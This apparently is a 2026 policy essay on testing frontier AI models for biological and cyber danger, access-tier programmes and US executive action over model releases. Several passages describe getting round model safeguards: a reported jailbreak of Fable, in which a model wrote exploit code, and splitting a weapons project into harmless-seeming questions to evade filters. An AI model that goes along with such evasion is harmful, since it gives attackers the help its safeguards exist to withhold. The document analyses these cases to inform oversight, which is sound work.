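People who already have the skills may gain more than novices, because they can tell when the model is wrong. For its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave teams of biologists, each with an AI specialist, 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the teams' work apart, and the best general team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

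Weapons experts were less impressed. On a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading specialist), biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4. Reviewers found that some of the model's doses and yields were guesses, and that it presented plans optimistically until an expert challenged them. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in an earlier trial with Mythos Preview, participants' virology plans had an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, and no one produced a complete protocol.

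The newest trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), found the least evidence that AI helps novices. To see whether their model, Beam, would add to the risk, the developers gave 20 people five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but ten people per model are too few to support that conclusion. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the true share of users who would do so could be as high as 39%. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could compare the two models but not measure how much either one helps.

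Automation could eventually make the argument about hands-on laboratory skill less important. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can do by itself.

### A break-in for $168

Cybersecurity is easier to test, because a practice network behaves much like a real one and nobody needs to handle a biological virus. AISI builds such networks and measures how far a model gets when it tries to break into them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that AISI couldn't tell whether the model could get into a well-defended system. AISI's networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

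By December 2026, AISI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and hadn't planted any way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

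AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. There were still no active defenders. The result therefore shows what the models can do against a carefully built network that nobody is monitoring, which is probably the situation at many small companies at night.

Cyberattacks differ from pandemics in almost every term of the formula. There are many more attackers, each success usually does much less harm, and an attacker who fails can try again. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 attempts. Defenders can use the same models at the same price to find flaws first, but a hospital with old equipment may know about one for months without being able to fix it.

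Whether such a model favours attackers depends partly on whether it is better at finding flaws or exploiting them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI's researchers, concluded that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend. Its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Organisations that used it to secure their software reported many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on looking.

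Finding a software flaw helps the software's owner as much as an attacker, but exploiting one helps the attacker more, especially when the flaw is public and customers haven't installed the update. Security teams can also use an exploit to show that a repair is urgent. If Epoch AI's researchers are right, the early Mythos model had improved most at exploiting flaws.

These results also go out of date fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months; the previous November, it had estimated eight months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At the newer rate, that length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, so a regulator could infer little about a new model from its verdict on the one it replaced.

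### How companies turn tests into decisions

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company has promised to add safeguards or limit a release. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

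OpenAI's scheme is similar. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process itself. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development.

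OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline is useful because comparing each model only with the latest substitute can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each makes an attacker 30% more likely to succeed than the one before. A regulator who compared each model only with its predecessor might approve all ten, although an attacker with the tenth would be almost 14 times as likely to succeed as one without any of them.

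Companies still sell some models that cross a threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI thought its December results supported that rating, but both are on sale with safeguards. Anthropic sells models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, with real-time filters on requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the weights.

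The companies also act before the evidence is conclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because "clearly ruling out" the danger was no longer possible, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. In September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because the model produced few new ideas and made mistakes that only experts could catch. It still restricted access to the model's dual-use biology abilities.

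That was a cautious choice, but Anthropic made it itself. "Significantly help" has no numerical definition, so two honest panels could reach different conclusions from the same results. A company can also revise its thresholds as models improve, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its recent changes. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a revision corrects a bad definition or spares the company an expensive decision.

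### What a test can rule out

No trial can measure an attacker's real chance of success, which was the number that mattered most in the example. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5 in 100,000, researchers would have to let 60,000 people attempt a real attack, and all of them would have to fail. Trials therefore use harmless stand-ins and shorter tasks, and somebody has to judge how the results apply to real attacks.

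A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the most out of the model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although doing so might have helped them find what was going wrong. Real users may also learn to get more out of a model with practice, or buy tools that do this for them. A low score from a model with its filters on is even less reassuring, since an attacker may later find a way past them.

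A high test score doesn't prove that a capability is dangerous. METR noted in its lessons from the trial that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, yet the models available that summer didn't measurably help novices finish the work. The Oxford study of medical chatbots found a similar gap between how well the models did alone and how well people did when using them.

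A multiple-choice test is still a cheap way to spot possible danger. When models scored far below experts, companies could reasonably treat that as evidence of safety. Models now outscore experts on most such tests, so only slower studies can provide that evidence. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out before it ended. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

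### Experts in persuasion

An AI system that is expert at persuasion is harder to judge than one that could help make a pathogen, because the same skill can win votes for a dishonest candidate or persuade people to take their medicine. It also produces nothing like a finished pathogen, which would show an examiner that a dangerous attempt had succeeded.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money.

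A second experiment suggests that secrecy adds less to a chatbot's persuasiveness than one might fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot argue covertly against 3,160 people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

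A rule that chatbots must disclose when they are trying to persuade someone would therefore not reduce the larger effect, though it would still be worth having for honesty's sake. But a free society also has the most reason to protect the open conversation, since people knew they were hearing an argument and could answer back.

The formula doesn't help much with persuasion. An AI system might slightly shift the views of a million people, and whether that counts as harm depends on what it persuaded them of. A government that made rules on that basis would be choosing which opinions its citizens may hear defended well, and American courts would probably strike those rules down. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework in 2023 but removed it in 2025, leaving the subject to its usage rules. Bans on particular abuses, such as fraud or impersonating an official, look more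 workable than a threshold for persuasiveness, but they wouldn't stop a lawful campaign from paying for far more AI conversations than its opponents can afford.

### Precaution and marginal risk

Some people would restrict a capability until its developer shows that it is safe. Part of their case comes from *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. On the precautionary view, wrongly allowing an AI biologist is worse than wrongly withholding one, because the result may be impossible to undo, whereas withholding it slows research until the regulator reverses its decision. Good evidence takes a year to produce and models change every few months, so a regulator that waits for proof of danger will always decide too late. The developer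 should pay for the evidence, since it knows the model best and profits from the sale.

Others would restrict a capability only if it adds meaningful risk beyond what attackers can already get. Without that comparison, the argument for restricting a capability would also justify restricting textbooks. Filters block legitimate researchers every day, while the attacks they prevent are mostly hypothetical. If a rival sells an equally capable model, attackers will use that one, and the restriction will affect only honest customers. Supporters of this view can also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and was released without leading to a catastrophe.

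That last point matters somewhat for hacking, where attacks are frequent enough that a jump would be noticeable, but hardly at all for pandemics. In the middle row of the example, a disaster would happen once in 250 years on average, so one would expect a few quiet months after a release whether or not the model was dangerous.

In biology, a repeat of the Active Site trial with current models could change minds on both sides. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. A trial of the same size would very probably detect a gap that large, and people who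 stress marginal risk would then have to accept that AI adds something the internet doesn't.

The opposite result would be harder to establish. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and telling 7% from 5% reliably would take roughly 3,000 people in each group. The precautionary side could also fairly object that novices are the wrong people to test, because a trained biologist with bad intentions starts much closer to success. None of the trials described here would reassure that side. To do so, a trial would have to give trained biologists the current models without filters, teach them to use the models well, and still find no meaningful advantage in the laboratory.

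A company can sell a closed model with strong filters while a trial runs, then loosen or tighten the filters when the results arrive. If the model's weights will be open, the trial has to finish before the company releases them.

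## Who should get the experts that are too dangerous for everyone?

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can sell a dangerous capability to some customers and withhold it from the rest. Under this arrangement, called tiered access, the level of capability users get depends on who they are and what they need. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

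### One model, two sets of filters

Suppose a biochemist asks Fable how to isolate the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, this way, though the request sounds sinister. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the example to show how hard it is to tell medical research from weapons research.

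A classifier, a smaller AI system trained to spot risky requests and answers, checks the conversation. If it finds something in a restricted area, Claude Opus, a less capable model, responds instead. Anthropic deliberately makes the classifier catch some requests that are very probably harmless, because a skilled attacker would disguise a weapons project as ordinary research.

A verified biologist can ask Mythos the same question and face looser biology filters. Each approval covers one field, so a security team approved to use Mythos's hacking skills still faces the usual biology filters.

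The public loses little outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The loss is large within those fields, and Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The company can also change which tasks it allows. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that since September, Fable has been able to look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. That seems a sensible limit, because writing exploits favours attackers more than looking for flaws does.

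### From an invitation list to an application form

Anthropic itself picked the first users of Mythos. It launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

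In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of these organisations work in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

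But Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, far too many to invite one by one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers it opened to applicants in October. A red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
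|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity, the work they do, secure logins | Also background checks, controlled devices and evidence of professional testing | Also authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
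| Users | No default limit for an organisation | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one credential in its own name, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply proof of recent work.

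Anthropic decides on applications and reviews those for Specialized Access with the US government. Glasswing's members move into that top tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic may refuse an applicant because of the country it operates in, for instance if a government there could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

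A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules give them no right to appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

Biologists had to wait longer. In August they could still use only Opus-class models for restricted work, although Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it had developed with the US government. Researchers can now apply to this Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters.

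OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Vetted organisations can use its main models for approved research, and can request access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, if they need it. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. Applicants also state on the form whether they have ways to report misconduct and a named person watching for insider threats.

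OpenAI's terms put more of the burden on the customer after approval. An approved organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone uses its credentials to break the terms, it must also pay for claims by third parties, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. This liability gives a laboratory a good reason to supervise its staff, though few could pay for a serious disaster. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, also at its sole discretion.

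### Who should come first

Security researchers use the term "differential access" for giving defenders powerful AI tools while keeping them from attackers. One framework, written for cybersecurity, sets out three approaches:

- Promote access to low-risk capabilities, by opening them to everyone and perhaps subsidising defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them.
- Manage access to riskier ones, by checking identities, limiting what each group can do and monitoring use.
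- Deny the most dangerous ones by default, with exceptions for a few defenders.

A developer chooses among these by considering the model, how well the defender could keep it safe, and how many other people depend on that defender. By these criteria, a company that maintains a widely used operating system would be among the first to get access. Mythos began close to denial by default, and Anthropic moved it towards managed access within six months.

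A rural hospital is a harder case because many people depend on it, but it may have nobody who could use a hacking model properly or protect it from thieves. Giving the hospital the model's results would be safer than giving it the model itself. A vetted team could use the model to attack the hospital's network, with permission, and then give the hospital a list of weaknesses to fix.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) applies this idea to a product called Claude Security. A business points it at its own code, Mythos looks for flaws, and the business receives a description of each one with a suggested repair. A person has to approve every repair. The business never gives Mythos instructions directly, so a dishonest employee would find it hard to turn the scan into an attack.

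### Which biology to restrict

In biology, a developer also has to decide which subjects to restrict. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose three sets of content. The most dangerous set is very narrow and includes how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the checks on DNA orders. They would have models refuse requests for this material and keep it out of training data, with a possible exception for specially vetted biosecurity testers.

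Verified scientists could get answers from the middle set, which covers subjects such as general methods for engineering viruses. Everyone could get answers about ordinary biology, including commonly known facts about dangerous subjects.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions: 249 for the narrowest set, 149 for the middle one and 144 for ordinary biology. A model on public sale should refuse the 398 questions in the first two sets and answer the 144 on ordinary biology. For a verified scientist, the same model should refuse only the 249 in the narrowest set and answer the other 293. A company can't do well on both the questions to refuse and the questions to answer by refusing everything, as it could on a test of only dangerous questions.

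Fable 5 fell far short of this ideal when it launched in June, because Anthropic knowingly blocked almost all biology queries. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. That is a persuasive defence of a temporary measure, and Anthropic did loosen the filter in August.

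Marshall and colleagues also want companies to agree on the boundaries, because if one company's model refuses a question, an attacker can ask another company's model. An attacker could still get around shared boundaries by dividing a dangerous project into twenty questions that each look like ordinary biology. Only a system that tracked the whole series would detect this.

### Two kinds of mistake

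Verification programmes will sometimes admit attackers and refuse honest people. Suppose 50,000 people apply, 20 of them malicious, and reviewers catch 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones. They would stop 18 attackers, admit two, and turn away 2,499 honest people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people refused would be malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence of malicious intent.

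| Rule | Attackers admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One application each | 2 | 2,499 |
| Everyone refused applies once more | About 4 | About 125 |
| Stricter review that catches 95% but refuses 20% of honest applicants | 1 | 9,996 |

If each review were independent, as in the second row, allowing a second application would help honest people a great deal but also let in about two more attackers. In practice, an honest tester who lacks a certificate will fail again for the same reason, while an attacker may come back with better forged documents. A human appeal, in which applicants could learn why they were refused and respond, would probably separate the two groups better than a second application.

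The stricter review keeps out one more attacker and refuses about 7,500 more honest applicants. If that attacker would do $50 million of damage, the stricter review is worthwhile only if a refusal costs an honest applicant less than about $6,700 on average. The same reasoning supports accepting more wrongful refusals in biology, where one attacker could do far more damage.

Vetting an organisation doesn't show that all its staff are honest. If reviewers admitted 47,000 organisations and each gave access to 20 employees, 940,000 people could use the model. If only one in 100,000 wanted to misuse it, that would be about nine people, several times the number of attackers who got through the application. This is a good reason for Anthropic to require background checks and limit the number of users in the upper tiers.

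A one-time identity check isn't enough, because it can't detect an approved scientist who gradually turns to something dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a system modelled on banks' efforts to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, and the AI company would then screen the model's answers and watch for suspicious patterns of use. Without verified identities, this monitoring might reveal misuse but not who is responsible.

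Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers object because the data may include trade secrets or details of flaws they haven't fixed. The company is developing a system that checks the data in the customer's own storage. Some customers with existing exemptions can already use Mythos without the usual retention.

### Who gets left out

Independent security researchers can apply for Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. They can use the model to confirm a flaw, but not to carry out the full range of authorised attacks allowed to an approved company. A new testing firm faces a similar problem if it has no public credential and has been in business for less than a year.

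There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because an organisation can control its staff's devices, limit which computers the model can reach, and could lose its business if an employee misuses the tool. But a law that excluded outsiders based only on the size of their organisation would be hard to defend. An individual could, for example, work on a supervised remote computer, with an established open-source foundation vouching for them. This would cost more to run than an identity check, but it would give access to people whose main disadvantage is that they work alone.

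Anthropic has tried to reach smaller defenders with money as well as access. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The credits help people who couldn't otherwise afford to run the model, but they don't give excluded researchers permission to use its restricted abilities.

Foreign users' access depends partly on a government that doesn't answer to them. An American export order interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic restored access first to a set of organisations in the United States. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was also available only to American organisations. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to give more organisations abroad access.

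People in other countries still benefit when an American company repairs software that the whole world uses. A hospital in Nairobi that installs a Linux update gets the same protection as one in Boston. But Linux developers won't repair the custom program that the Nairobi hospital uses for its patient records, and the hospital's own engineers may not be able to get the best tool for repairing it.

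The same programmes may also concentrate expertise among organisations that already have a lot of it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Cisco and Nvidia. Starting with them was a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it also gave them months of practice with a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't use.

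If the same organisations get each new model first, they will always be one step ahead, even though everyone eventually receives the old ones. Moving Glasswing's members into the top tier without a new review makes this repeated early access more likely. The advantage from any one model may be brief. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

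Anthropic has a conflict of interest too. It decides which other companies may build security products on Mythos, and it also sells its own, Claude Security. A company that sells a competing scanner needs separate approval for the product, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model themselves. That rule has a safety purpose, but it also protects Anthropic's product from some competition. North Carolina's dentists were in a similar position when their board ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth.

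An outside body could hear appeals and publish how many applicants of each kind were refused. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be the best place for large projects of this sort. Such a body would need enough technical staff to understand the risks, and rules to stop the large firms from controlling it.

### Did the head start help?

Defenders with early access found real flaws. In the weeks before Glasswing's launch, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic announced them.

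According to Anthropic, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June that they rated as high or critical severity. The company said the main delay was now in checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and repairing them.

The size of the backlog affects how much a head start helps. If 50 partners divide ten thousand flaws equally, each gets 200. A partner that checked and repaired one every working day would need 40 weeks to finish. If attackers got a comparable model after 26 weeks, 70 of the 200 flaws would still be open, and customers who hadn't installed the updates would also be exposed to many of the others. More repair staff could therefore help such a partner more than a better model for finding flaws.

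None of these figures measures how many attacks the early access prevented. Anthropic counted the flaws itself, and the partners may have found some of them because they spent more on the search. A better study would compare similar software projects with and without early access on how many serious flaws were repaired, how quickly users installed the repairs, and how many successful attacks followed.

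## Who decides today which advanced models may be sold?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who could buy it. Congress has not passed a law requiring approval before an advanced model goes on sale, but since June, Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept models from most customers until the Trump administration agreed to a wider release.

### An order that disclaims licensing

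President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking ability. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

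All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and that courts would have blocked the attempt at once.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or the criteria are too narrow. The criteria are narrow in that the test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was bad at breaking into networks wouldn't qualify.

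### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

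The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

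Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could do it.

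If that's right, the jailbreak added no risk, and withdrawing Fable took nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, agreed with it. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), he told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action.

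There was still a reasonable case for acting quickly. The warning came from a company that invests in Anthropic and rents it computers, and so had little to gain from a false alarm. A jailbreak that exposed something minor might lead to others that exposed Mythos's full abilities, in a product on sale to the public. Officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown within days, but not a successful attack on hospitals. They also had few tools. Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies. These arguments support a short pause, but they are less convincing for an 18-day shutdown, because comparing Fable with older models shouldn't take that long.

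On 26 June the department allowed a set of American organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. Fable stayed offline for several more days, although it had far stronger safeguards. This order suggests that officials were worried about who would use the models as well as what the models could do, since they could review the short list of Mythos customers but could not review all of Fable's.

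Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could not tell from these statements whether its own model would pass.

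Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### What export law can do

Export law let the department act quickly. Officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, and violating it can be a crime. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the department's decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than arguing that their decision was unreasonable.

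But export law doesn't let the department stop an American company from selling to Americans. The June letter stopped sales to Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans. Export law also deals with where a technology goes and what foreigners might do with it, so it doesn't address bad advice from an AI doctor.

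The letter's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the department cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter's licence requirement applied to every foreign national, including Canadians.

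The department would also have to show that using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated the use of software over the internet as outside the rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members didn't think the department already had that power.

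The government's best reply is probably that foreign labs could use distillation to extract some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rule on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempts a program's object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

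Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. This theory is closer to the actual danger, but it justifies blocking only those answers, not the whole model, unless the company's filters don't work. So the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Because the department withdrew the controls a week later, the courts may never decide whether the letter was lawful. If they don't, the department could send another letter, and the developer that received it would have to obey it or risk prosecution to test the law.

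### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, with the administration's approval. It had planned a general release but limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including defenders. OpenAI had judged the model to be below its own "Critical" threshold for hacking, so the government was asking for more caution than the company's rules required. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light".

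Critics from different political camps call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for government approval that no statute requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Adam Conner makes a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

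The White House denies this and says participation is voluntary. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also described its limits as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. Legally, both are right, because OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule. But by the government's own account, Anthropic had refused a request two weeks earlier and then lost the use of its two best models, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused, even without being threatened.

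The administration also influences the choice of customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of companies that get their most capable models early. CNBC relied on only two anonymous sources, and the White House again called participation voluntary. Still, the report fits what both companies said publicly in June about their approved partners.

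A government has some good reasons to be involved in that choice. It may know from secret intelligence that an applicant works for a foreign spy agency, and it can judge which power companies most need help. Unlike Anthropic, officials have no security product to sell, though they may favor political friends.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. They went through it the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

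Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders didn't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to AISI, whose tests of American models have provided some of the best public evidence on hacking.

Officials are justified in keeping the test itself secret. If they published it, developers could train their models on it, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. Medical boards keep exam questions secret for similar reasons, but they publish who must take the exam, who marks it and how a candidate can appeal. Publishing the equivalent rules for AI models would not help attackers.

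Because the framework is secret, people who haven't read it also can't tell whether the standard is consistent. In June the administration held GPT-5.6 back from the general public for 12 days. OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a practice network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over. Perhaps the safeguards have improved enough to justify this, or perhaps officials have become less cautious.

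Conner worries mainly about favouritism. In his article for the Center for American Progress, he imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. He also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which his family has invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that under secret rules nobody could find out. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants it to disclose any restriction and let courts review it.

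Courts can do little about a government request. A company that complies has no order to challenge in court, and one that hopes to release another model in three months has good reason not to annoy the officials who will review it. The executive order also gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government.

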